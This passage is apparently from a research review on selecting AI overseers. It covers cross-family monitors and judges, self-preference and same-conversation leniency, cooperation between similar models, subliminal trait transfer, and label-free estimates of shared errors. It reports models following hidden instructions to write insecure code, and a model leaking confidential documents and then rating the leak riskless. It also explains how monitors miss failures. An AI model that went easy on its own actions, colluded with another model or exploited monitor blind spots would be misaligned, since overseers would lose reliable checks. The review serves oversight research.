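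In the table, GPT, the mismatched reviewer, fixed as many of Claude's wrong drafts as Claude did, but it made ten more correct drafts wrong than Claude did. A reviewer that only raised objections would have done less damage, because someone could have rejected the bad objections. Claude had only ten wrong drafts, which is far too few to tell which reviewer detects more of its errors.

### Auditing a misled judge

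An overseer may also need to correct a judge that was misled by text in its prompt. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-72B multiple-choice questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology, with added text that could mislead it. They used four kinds of text: a claim that 87% of respondents had chosen a certain option (bandwagon), a claim that leading professors had chosen it (authority), a statement that the user favored it (sycophancy), and an irrelevant paragraph (distraction). A second model then read the same prompt together with Qwen's reasoning and gave the final answer.

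The table shows the percentage of correct final answers. The second column is each auditor's average when it answered the questions alone, without seeing Qwen's reasoning.

| Auditor of Qwen2.5-72B | Alone, average | Bandwagon | Authority | Distraction | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83.0 | 66.5 | 95.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78.0 | 88.7 | 82.8 | 94.0 | 64.0 |
| GLM-5 | 77.4 | 57.5 | 71.5 | 93.0 | 89.0 |
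| MiniMax-M2.5 | 84.6 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 90.5 | 82.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.0 | 41.5 | 58.5 | 79.0 | 69.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 88.6 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 80.5 | 71.5 |

Kimi was the hardest model to mislead when it answered alone, yet it was the worst auditor on bandwagon and authority biases. The bandwagon score with Kimi as auditor was 40.0%, less than half of Qwen's score with no auditor, so Kimi must have replaced many correct answers with wrong ones. Overall, 13 of the 20 pairings of outside auditor and bias gave worse results than no audit.

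The auditor's instructions may have contributed to Kimi's collapse. The template that Wang and colleagues print has the auditor choose the better response by answering "A or B", although questions in this dataset can have up to ten options. An auditor that took this literally would get many of them wrong. If Kimi did, its collapse reflects how it followed the prompt more than how well it can judge Qwen's reasoning.

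The study doesn't settle whether an auditor from the same family is worse. In its same-family test, Qwen2.5-72B audited the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, while the outside auditors checked Qwen2.5-72B. The final answers in the same-family test were correct 80.7% of the time on average. That would rank second to the 82.4% reached with GPT-4o as auditor, but the two auditors were correcting different models. A fair comparison would need Qwen2.5-72B to be audited by another Qwen model or a second copy of itself.

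The results show the risk of choosing an auditor by how different it is from the model it oversees. The researchers compared models' responses to five test prompts, and Kimi's differed most from Qwen's. Choosing by that difference alone would have selected Kimi, as would choosing by accuracy when misled, and Kimi scored 48.0% on held-out authority questions. Testing each auditor on 100 of Qwen's answers selected GPT-4o, which scored 83.0%.

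The best auditor also depended on the bias. Using GPT-4o for three biases and GLM-5 for sycophancy gave 88.4% accuracy on held-out questions, compared with 82.4% for GPT-4o throughout and 80.5% with no auditor. Choosing auditors this way requires knowing beforehand which bias a prompt contains, and real prompts aren't labeled by bias.

### Adding a model to a panel

A developer can use an overseer from another family alongside a related one. The evidence for using another family is stronger in this case than when the outside overseer replaces the related one.

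Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested 16 monitors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 2,904 coding sessions. An AI editor had inserted failures such as exposed passwords, deleted files or ignored instructions into real sessions. Each monitor scored the severity of the failure from 1 to 10, and the researchers compared these scores with reference scores.

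A monitor's residual is the reference score minus the monitor's score. If two monitors underrate the same sessions, their residuals are correlated, and averaging their scores does little to correct the error. Residual correlations reached 0.78 among Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Gemini models showed no similar pattern, so monitors from the same developer do not always make the same mistakes.

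Every best-performing group of two or three monitors combined different families, but the gains were small. Claude Opus 4.8 alone had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores, where 1 would mean ranking the sessions in exactly the same order. Adding GPT-5.5 raised the correlation to 0.91, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.92. Apollo Research chose these groups after seeing the results and evaluated them on the same sessions, so even these small gains are probably overestimated.

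A further problem is that the reference scores also came from AI models. Several models scored, reviewed and corrected each session, using information about the inserted failure that the monitors lacked. The researchers adjusted this process until it matched their judgment in 99 of 100 cases they checked by hand. Still, a group of different models might match the reference scores better simply because it resembles the process that produced them. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 agreed with each other (0.93) more than either agreed with the reference, which could mean that they share a bias or that they are sometimes right when the reference is wrong.

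*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared two options, replacing a reviewer and adding one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Reviewers looked for the errors without seeing the conversation that produced the text. On a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms, a single review by GPT-5.4 scored 32.1 and one by a fresh copy of Claude scored 28.6. The difference was not statistically significant.

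The difference was clearer with two reviews. One Claude review and one GPT review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%). But two GPT reviews found 76 of 145 errors, nearly as many as the 82 the mixed pair found in the same set. Much of the gain over two Claude reviews may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer.

The study is also small, and its headline figures come from a favorable combination of runs. Depending on the run, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%. The records of the Claude reviews contain no raw model output, so Song could not verify them.

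Strong models from different companies can still make different mistakes on some yes-or-no checks. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested whether models could tell if an agent's work met a list of requirements, and reports that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. If overlap means the errors two models both made as a share of all errors either made, and the models erred equally often, each model shared about 28% of its errors with another on research tasks and 34% on coding tasks. By comparison, a judge in Kohli's panel was wrong on about 59% of the items that another judge got wrong.

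### Teaching a stronger model

Labeling training data tests an overseer differently, because the student model can learn from its supervisor's knowledge without copying all of its mistakes. Goel and colleagues studied this by pairing each of four weak models (1 to 3 billion parameters) with each of three strong ones (7 to 9 billion) and testing the 12 pairs on 15 language tasks.

For each task, the researchers first fine-tuned the weak model into a specialist. The specialist labeled new examples, and the strong model trained on those labels without seeing the correct answers. The training method gave some weight to the strong model's own confident predictions, so the strong model did not have to copy every label. Before this training, the researchers used CAPA to measure how similar the two models' mistakes were.

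Strong models learned more from supervisors whose mistakes were less like their own. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but much of it reflected differences in accuracy. A model that starts far behind its supervisor has more to learn, and its answers also tend to differ more from the supervisor's. After the researchers controlled for the gap in accuracy, the correlation was −0.35, and the share of variation that similarity accounts for fell from about 72% to 12%.

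The students started with an average accuracy of 75.1%, compared with 79.2% for the specialists. After training on the specialists' labels, the students reached 82.5%, higher than the specialists themselves. Training on the correct answers instead would have brought them to 86.3%. The researchers estimate that a student could reach 89.2% if it also learned everything its specialist got right.

To test whether students learned from their supervisors, the researchers looked at questions that the supervisor got right but the strong model got wrong even after training on correct answers. The students answered 42.2% of these correctly. Some of that is probably luck, since two training runs of the same model don't make identical mistakes. The rest suggests that a weaker supervisor can teach things that correct answers alone did not.

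The experiment supports choosing a supervisor whose mistakes differ from those of the model it supervises, but it did not test whether the supervisor should come from another family. It also doesn't show that the difference in mistakes causes the improvement. To show that, researchers would have to make the supervisor's mistakes less similar to the model's without changing the supervisor's accuracy, which Goel and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem.

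### Why the results differ

A developer who replaces an overseer loses whatever the old one was good at. If the old overseer catches 60 of 100 errors and the new one catches a different 60, the developer catches no more errors than before, even though the two overseers have little in common. Using both could catch up to 100. An outside model can therefore be a valuable addition even if it is no better as a replacement, as in Song's results. However, each additional overseer can raise its own false alarms.

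Panels that average their scores benefit for a related reason. By Kohli's formula, averaging two equally good monitors leaves (1 + r)/2 of the variance from random error in their scores, where r is their residual correlation. A second monitor removes 11% of that variance at a correlation of 0.78, as for the closest Claude models, and would remove 25% at 0.5. Running the same model again mainly removes random variation and leaves its consistent biases in place.

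A better ranking does not necessarily mean a panel catches more failures. Two of the sessions Apollo Research describes illustrate this. In one, an agent ran a full production process when its task was only to fix a bug. In the other, an agent saved a website token that was meant to be public.

| Monitor | Production run (reference score 8) | Public token (reference score 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
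| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Average | 6 | 3.7 |

The panel's average ranks the serious failure above the trivial one, while GPT-5.5 gives both the same score. But if a score of 7 triggers an alert, the panel's average misses the serious failure, which GPT-5.5 would have flagged on its own. A cutoff of 5 would fix this, so the developer has to choose a new cutoff for the panel before its better ranking can improve detection. Apollo Research has not yet published its yes-or-no results, so its study can't be compared directly with the false-agreement figures.

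Differences in ability explain much of the remaining conflict. In both the code-review and auditing experiments, the choice of overseer mattered more than whether it came from another family.

### What would settle the dispute

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring how often an overseer accepts the overseen model's actual errors, as well as the overseer's overall accuracy. Song suggests independently varying the writer, the reviewer and the information the reviewer receives, to separate their effects.

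To separate the effect of replacing an overseer from the effect of adding one, the experiment should start with an overseer from the same family as the model being overseen and record which errors it misses. In one arm, researchers would replace that overseer with an equally accurate model from another family. In the other, they would keep it and add either a second run of that overseer, a sibling from its family, or the outside model. Every arrangement would need the same false alarm rate on correct work.

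Models from several families would have to serve as both writers and overseers. Otherwise, one unusually good model could make its whole family look like a good source of overseers. The researchers should also report severity rankings and yes-or-no decisions from the same sessions. People rather than models should decide which sessions contain real failures.

The experiment would need far more errors than most of these studies had. Suppose two overseers judge the same errors and reach different verdicts on 30% of them. Researchers would need about 230 errors to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten misses per 100 at the usual level of statistical significance. They would need about 2,600 for a difference of three per 100, which is about the size that Gorbett and colleagues' averages imply. Xiang and colleagues had 43 wrong drafts, ten of them Claude's.

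## Whether overseers are lenient towards related models

An overseer closely related to the model it oversees may understand that model well but still judge its faults too leniently. Researchers have studied three ways this could happen: a judge may prefer answers that resemble its own, a model may be lenient towards actions it has just taken, and two similar models may cooperate with each other.

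### Self-preference and shared mistakes

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that GPT-4 could recognize its own text, and that this ability was linked to self-preference. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) criticizes their method of comparing a judge's scores for its own outputs with its scores for other models' outputs. A judge that writes better answers than the other models should give its own answers higher scores, so the gap alone doesn't show bias.

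Leaderboards that use an AI judge often try to avoid self-preference by leaving the judge out of the rankings. Goel and colleagues tested whether this is enough. They had nine judges mark free-form answers from 39 models. They also collected multiple-choice answers from the same models to calculate each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge, measured with CAPA.

Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

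The marks a judge gave a model correlated with the model's similarity to that judge, at 0.84 on average. Much of this comes from accuracy, because strong models earn higher marks and also tend to be more similar to strong judges. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, so similarity explains 12% to 42% of the variation in marks that accuracy leaves unexplained. Similarity mattered most for small judges, while large judges' marks followed accuracy more closely.

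These results don't necessarily show leniency. Suppose a judge gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and 300 wrong, and accepts only answers that match its own. Models A and B both get 500 questions right, but A shares more of the judge's mistakes.

| Answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and the judge agrees | 400 | 400 |
| Right, but the judge disagrees | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong in the same way as the judge | 150 | 30 |
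| Wrong in some other way | 350 | 470 |
| Marked right by the judge | 550 | 430 |

The judge gives A 55% and B 43%, although the two models are equally accurate and the judge favors neither. Goel and colleagues' judges had no answer key, so shared mistakes of this kind could explain some or all of the effect.

### Comparing judges with people

Spiliopoulou and colleagues used human ratings to separate bias from quality. Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts. Three trained people rated each answer on qualities such as completeness and factual accuracy, and the same nine models then rated all the answers too. In simplified form, the researchers fitted this equation for each judge:

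judge's rating = a + b × human rating + c × own + d × relative

Here "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and "relative" is 1 if another model from the judge's family wrote it and 0 otherwise. The term a accounts for judges that are generous to every model, and b measures how closely the judge follows human opinion. The self-preference is c, and the preference for relatives is d. For example, if a is 0, b is 0.8 and c is 0.25, and people rate two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and an unrelated model's answer 0.40.

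GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. GPT and Claude judges also overrated answers from related models, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The self-preference was about 0.02 on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1. This is small, but about as large as the gaps between leading models in such rankings.

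The method treats human ratings as the true quality of an answer. If judges value something that people overlook, and answers from related models have more of it, the equation will count this as family bias. The main results did not change when the researchers controlled for answer length or replaced the human ratings with those of other AI judges.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest subtracting the estimated bias from a judge's scores. This could make a related overseer fairer without replacing it. But the developer would need a new estimate for each kind of work, because most models in the study favored themselves more on open-ended questions than on summaries.

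### Familiar text

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) examined only judges' preference for related models. Judges from four open model families compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, and no judge rated its own text. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in total. The table shows how often judges preferred each family's answers, counting ties as half.

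| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |

Comparing different judges on the same answers is important for measuring leniency. Qwen's judge gave 62% support to Qwen's answers and an average of 46% to the other families', which looks like a bias of 16 points. Yi's judge gave almost equal support to Yi's answers and the others', which looks like no bias. But the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly. Once the comparison accounts for this, the two judges favor their own family's answers equally.

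The average difference was 6.7 points. Differences in quality do not seem to explain it, because the effect was just as strong after the researchers controlled for which answer people preferred. They could do this for only 248 comparisons, and the human raters often disagreed, so some differences in quality may remain unaccounted for.

A judge may instead prefer text that it would have been likely to write itself. Researchers can measure this using the probability the judge assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) in an answer. On average, the judges assigned each token about twice the probability when the answer came from another model in their own family as when it came from a different family. When Awuni and colleagues added this measure to their regression, the same-family effect shrank by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

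They do not claim that familiarity causes 61% of the preference. Familiar text may have other qualities that the judge prefers, or a third factor may make it both more predictable and more appealing. A better test would change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality. If familiarity is the cause, choosing a judge from another family may not be enough, because the overseen model's outputs could be just as familiar to an outside model trained on them.

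The order of the answers was a more serious problem. Reversing it changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and in 78.8% when Gemma was the judge. The researchers counted these pairs as ties, which may also have hidden some of the preference for related models.

### A judge with an answer key

One small test found no bias towards a related model. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) had models read academic papers and draw diagrams of what causes what. DeepSeek v3.2 graded the diagrams, including some by the related model DeepSeek-R1. To check for favoritism, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash grade many of the same diagrams and compared the two judges' scores.

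| Author of the diagrams | Average gap between the DeepSeek and Gemini scores |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.128 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.114 |

The gap between the judges' scores for DeepSeek-R1 differed from the gaps for the other models by at most 0.014. It should have stood out if the DeepSeek judge had favored a related model. The paper contradicts itself about which judge gave the higher scores, so it is unclear whether this small difference helped or hurt DeepSeek-R1.

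This judge could compare each diagram with the original paper and with a diagram drawn by the paper's human authors, while the judges in the other studies had to rely more on their own knowledge or preferences. Having reference material may leave less room for favoritism, but one judge grading one related model is not enough to establish this.

### Judging in the same conversation

Some coding agents write a change to a program and then, in the same conversation, judge whether it is safe to accept. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found that this setup makes models more lenient.

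Unlike the studies of self-preference, this study kept the action the same and varied only where it appeared in the conversation. In the baseline, the model received the action in a new conversation, as part of the user's message. In the other two arrangements, the model rated the action either in the same response that produced it or in a later response.

In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote fixes for real software problems and then rated how likely each was to be correct. The researchers ran the projects' own tests to find out which fixes worked.

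| How the model rated GPT-5's code | AUC |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, in a new conversation | 0.99 |
| GPT-5, in a later response | 0.92 |
| GPT-5, in the same response | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with the code placed as if Claude had written it | 0.99 |

GPT-5 ranked a random working fix and a random broken one in the wrong order about 1% of the time when it rated them in a new conversation, and 11% of the time when it rated them in the same response. In the same response, its ratings rose more for broken code than for working code, which made the two harder to tell apart.

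The researchers also hid instructions to write insecure code in program comments, and kept the cases where models followed them. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve this code when they judged it in the conversation where they had written it. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes leaked confidential documents by email. It rated some of these leaks 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 right after carrying them out. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

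Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference to its ratings. In new conversations, average ratings usually stayed within half a point out of 10 whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Giving a model more room to reason did not consistently help either.

Developers often test monitors on a fixed set of examples that other models or people wrote, and the bias was usually much weaker or absent on those examples. A monitor could therefore pass such a test and still be too lenient towards its own actions once deployed. The experiments used short, simple conversations, so the size of the effect in long agent sessions is unknown.

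### Whether a new conversation is enough

For this bias, a new conversation seems to work as well as a different model. GPT-5 reached an AUC of 0.99 on its own code when it saw the code in a new conversation, the same as Claude. Starting a new conversation is also much simpler than bringing in another company's model, though it takes more compute than asking a follow-up question because the overseer has to process the text again.

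But both scores are so close to perfect that this test could hardly have shown any remaining advantage for Claude. Harder tasks might show a difference.

Starting a new conversation also leaves other problems unsolved. A second copy of a model has the same gaps in its knowledge as the first. It may still prefer familiar text, as Awuni and colleagues' judges did even though none had written the answers it rated. Lu and colleagues' more accurate verifiers accepted more of their own family's wrong solutions, although they saw each solution without earlier context.

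Nor does self-attribution easily explain the charitable readings in METR's investigation, because METR's AI analysts were reading other agents' transcripts.

A developer can separate these effects by comparing three reviewers on the same work: the original model in the same conversation, a copy of it in a new conversation, and an equally accurate model from another family. The difference between the first two shows the effect of starting a new conversation, and the difference between the last two shows the effect of changing families.

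### Cooperation between similar models

Khullar and colleagues point out that a model that is lenient towards itself can look as if it is colluding with another copy, even when it has no plan to deceive anyone. Such leniency is therefore not proof of deliberate coordination. Whether similar models are better at coordinating when they try to is a separate question.

Potter and colleagues studied this with all 276 possible pairs of 23 models, including each model paired with itself. They measured cooperation with four games. The table shows how much the average result improved from the least similar pairs to the most similar, with similarity measured by CKA. The figure for word guessing is the one they report, and the others are calculated from their reported slopes.

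| Game | What the players do | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Word guessing | One player gives a one-word hint and the other guesses the secret word | 66% |
| Public goods | Each player decides how much money to put into a shared pot | 27% |
| Divide a dollar | Each player names a share, and both get nothing if the total exceeds a dollar | 24% |
| Beauty contest | Each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average of both players' numbers | 4% |

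The public goods game comes closest to testing willingness to cooperate. The pot grows by 30% and the two players split it equally, so each dollar contributed returns 65 cents to each player. Contributing a dollar therefore costs the contributor 35 cents but leaves the pair 30 cents better off. Players with more similar representations ended up with more money.

Model family alone did not explain the pattern. CKA was still the strongest predictor of cooperation after the researchers accounted for whether the models were identical, came from the same family, used the same tokenizer or differed in size. This link also held after they accounted for differences in general ability. It was strongest for the early layers, which suggests it has to do with how models interpret words.

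In four writing tasks, pairs of more similar models (those with higher CKA) also produced fewer distinct responses, although response quality did not clearly change. This is some reason to use a team of dissimilar overseers when the aim is to come up with many possible problems, but the tasks were ones like writing haiku and stories, not auditing.

The games are weak evidence about oversight because no player had to report on the other. The players were also supposed to do well and were allowed to cooperate to do so, whereas an overseer that concealed a fault would be going against its instructions. Success at word guessing may also show only that two models understand each other, which would be useful in an honest overseer.

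Potter and colleagues expect the relationship to depend on context. Their results are a reason to test whether high CKA is associated with missed misconduct, but they do not show that it is. The test would have to distinguish an overseer that fails to notice misconduct from one that notices it and stays silent.

### Subliminal learning

Related models can also influence each other through training data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that a model can pass on a preference through data that appears unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, in which researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student sometimes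 becomes more likely to name cats as its favorite animal, although its fine-tuning data included neither the instruction nor the word "cats".

Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation for models that start with the same weights. A simplified version treats the teacher's preference as a small change t to those weights. Let J be the matrix that describes how small changes in the weights affect the model's outputs, so that the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jt. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by s = ηJᵀJt, where η is the size of the step. Multiplying the two changes together gives:

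t · s = η‖Jt‖² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. It moves partly in the teacher's direction whenever their outputs differ, even on lists of numbers. This guarantee doesn't hold if the student starts with different weights, because the same change in outputs then requires a different change in weights. The argument also doesn't show that the student moves far enough to adopt the preference.

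In practice, the effect is inconsistent. Nief and colleagues attribute the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computing resources by freezing the model's weights and training a small add-on. A setting called rank determines the add-on's size. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, but the effect faded at higher ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights.

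The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. A student trained at rank 32 with Qwen's standard instructions named wolves in 50.4% of answers when those instructions were present and in 12.9% when they were absent. Without any training, the figure was 8.9%.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms that subliminal learning occurs, but finds it much stronger in Qwen than in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral.

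### How much the models need in common

Newer results indicate that subliminal learning requires neither a shared base model nor LoRA. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced it in a small Pythia model while training all its weights. They also found it between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures.

However, the effect was usually much weaker between different models. The table shows how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal was stronger than that of every comparison student, whose training data came from a teacher without the preference. The last column shows the typical rise in the animal's probability in those cases.

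| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every comparison student | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

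There were exceptions, including a rise of 61.1 points between two Pythia models with different starting weights and data order. Choosing a teacher from another family therefore makes the effect less likely but does not rule it out. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for the weaker transfer. It treats a preference as a direction in the model's activations and finds that part of this direction is specific to each model, so another model picks up less of it.

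Nief and colleagues studied chat models with billions of parameters, while the Pythia model that Tang and colleagues trained in full has only 160 million. Subliminal learning without LoRA may therefore be easier to produce in small models, but nobody has tested the two explanations in the same experiment.

### Consequences for oversight

Subliminal learning happens when a model's weights change. An overseer's weights don't change when it reads a transcript, so these experiments don't show that a monitor picks up preferences from the model it watches. They give little support to the argument of LessWrong user cam, who cited subliminal learning as one reason for requiring outside monitors.

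The results matter more for overseers that help train other models. In another of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the student wrote the text, and the teacher's probabilities for each next token served as the training signal. This method transferred preferences more consistently and with less training, even though the researchers removed texts that mentioned the animal. A few hundred different texts were enough to produce about 90% of the effect. Verdicts of right or wrong contain much less information than these probabilities, and might transfer preferences less strongly.

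A developer that checks the student afterwards should look for more than the teacher's exact preference. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that a teacher that preferred emerald could make "green" gain more than "emerald" in the student's answers. In about three-quarters of the paper's 900 tests, some other answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred. The paper studied only teachers and students that started as the same model.

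A deployed model could also influence its monitor if a company builds the monitor by fine-tuning a copy of the deployed model on that model's own transcripts. The deployed model would then be the teacher and the monitor the student. The two would share a base model, the condition under which Tang and colleagues found the strongest transfer. None of these studies tested a monitor built this way.

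## Choosing an overseer when the correct answers are unknown

Researchers measure shared errors by comparing models' verdicts with an answer key. Developers need overseers most where there is no key, because the work is new, too plentiful or too difficult for people to check. Developers can still see where two models agree, but agreement is weak evidence that the models are right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on graduate-level science. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. This result covers only one model's agreement with itself, but in a smaller check, GPT and two Claude models also chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

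Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement. Two judges who agree on everything could both be right every time or both be wrong every time. But if they disagree on 250 of 1,000 yes-or-no items, one of them must be wrong on each of the 250. They therefore make at least 250 errors between them, and at least one judge has an error rate of 12.5% or more. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this reasoning to build an alarm that goes off only when at least one judge must fall short of a chosen standard, though it can't identify which one.

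*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If three judges each score an answer 8 out of 10, its true quality could be 8, or it could be 5 with every judge scoring it 3 points too high.

### Estimating errors from agreement

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) presents a method for estimating error rates without an answer key. Dawid and Skene developed it for patient records, where several observers may record the same fact differently. The method alternates between estimating the true answers from the observers' reports, giving more weight to reliable observers, and using those answers to re-estimate how reliable each observer is.

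The usual version assumes that observers err independently once the true answer is fixed. If three models each have an error rate e on yes-or-no claims, any two of them should then agree on this share of the claims:

(1 − e)² + e²

The method can work backwards from the observed agreement to e. The table shows what happens when the errors overlap.

| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
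| Each model's real error rate | 20% | 20% |
| Claims that both models in a pair get wrong | 4% | 12% |
| Claims on which the pair agrees | 68% | 84% |
| Error rate inferred from agreement | 20% | 9% |

The overlap makes the models agree more often, which leads the method to overestimate their accuracy. A developer might use the inferred 9% error rate as a ceiling on false agreement, since two models can't both be wrong more often than the better one is. The actual rate of false agreement is 12%, so that ceiling is too low.

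Gorbett and colleagues found such failures in practice. When they estimated ceilings from models' yes-or-no answers, measured false agreement exceeded the ceiling in 132 of 379 comparisons, including 51 of the 78 on film reviews. Other ceilings were too high to be useful; the median on BoolQ was 42.5%.

Adding judges does not necessarily help. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that a method assuming independence can keep making errors at a constant rate however many judges it uses, even if every judge is better than chance. Their method models the dependence between judges and did better than the classical methods on three real datasets, but it has to assume a particular form of dependence. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show that if errors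 can depend on one another in any way, unlabeled verdicts are compatible with any share of true claims from 0% to 100%.

Testing an overseer on answers already known to be right or wrong narrows the range of possible error rates for the model it oversees. Suppose an overseer flags 12% of a model's answers, and earlier tests showed that it flags at least 70% of wrong answers and passes at least 95% of right ones. By Chen and colleagues' formula, between 7% and 17% of the answers are wrong. This range is valid only if those test rates still hold for the new answers.

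### The consistency floor

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove, without labels, that two models share some errors. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", so that exactly one is true. They then ask both models about each claim separately. If both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, whichever one it is. The share of pairs on which this happens is called the consistency floor because the false-agreement rate can't be lower.

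In their example, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them.

| What the two models do | Pairs | Shared error? | Provable without labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept both claims | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Both accept the false claim, but at least one rejects the true claim | 4 | Yes | No |
| At least one rejects the false claim | 90 | No | No |

False agreement is 10%, and its floor is 6%. The floor is certain to hold for these 100 pairs but is only an estimate for other claims. The usual 95% confidence interval for 6 out of 100 is about 2% to 13%.

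The other four shared errors leave no contradiction that both models share. If both models wrongly accept "larger" and reject "smaller", their verdicts look the same as those of two models that are right about a different pair of numbers. No amount of unlabeled data can separate the two cases without further assumptions. The best upper limit on these errors available without labels is the share of pairs on which both models accept the same claim. This limit is too high to be useful, since its median was 71% to 94% across the datasets when the models answered in text.

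The share of false agreement that the floor certifies depends heavily on how the models give their verdicts. The table compares text answers with mass-mean probes, which classify claims from a model's activations.

| Source of the verdicts | Geometry of Truth | BoolQ | Whether one text implies another | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers, usual cutoff | 98% | 74% | 71% | 85% |
| Text answers, accepting as many claims as the probes | 78% | 33% | 30% | 45% |
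| Probes trained on both claims in each pair | 77% | 5% | 21% | 34% |
| Probes trained on one claim in each pair | 81% | 20% | 46% | 32% |

The floor in the first row is high partly because the models tended to say yes to everything, which produces many contradictions. Probes that learn from both claims in a pair tend to answer consistently, so the floor misses more of their shared errors. A low floor may therefore mean that two models share few errors, or only that they rarely contradict themselves.

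The pairs also have to be true opposites. "The policy covers flood damage" and "The policy excludes some flood damage" can both be true, so two models that accept both statements may be right. The researchers built their pairs from existing datasets, but a developer would have to generate new ones and check a sample.

### Ranking claims for human review

The floor shows that shared errors exist, but not which of the claims that both models accept are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues therefore tested ways to rank those claims so that people can check the most doubtful ones first.

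One method trains a classifier, called a detector, on labeled examples to distinguish shared errors from correct agreement using both models' activations. Another method uses the margin, which measures how close the less confident of two probes is to its cutoff. The margin requires no labels beyond those used to train the probes.

| Ranking method | Labels it needs | AUC, mass-mean probes | AUC, logistic probes |
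|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | From the same dataset | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Detector | From other datasets | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Margin | None beyond the probes' own | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The detector is useful mainly when the developer already has labels for the right kind of data. On new datasets it did worse than the margin, and for some pairs of models it ranked claims worse than chance. Reviewing the 10% of agreed claims with the smallest margins would find errors in about 23% of them, compared with 10% of a random selection.

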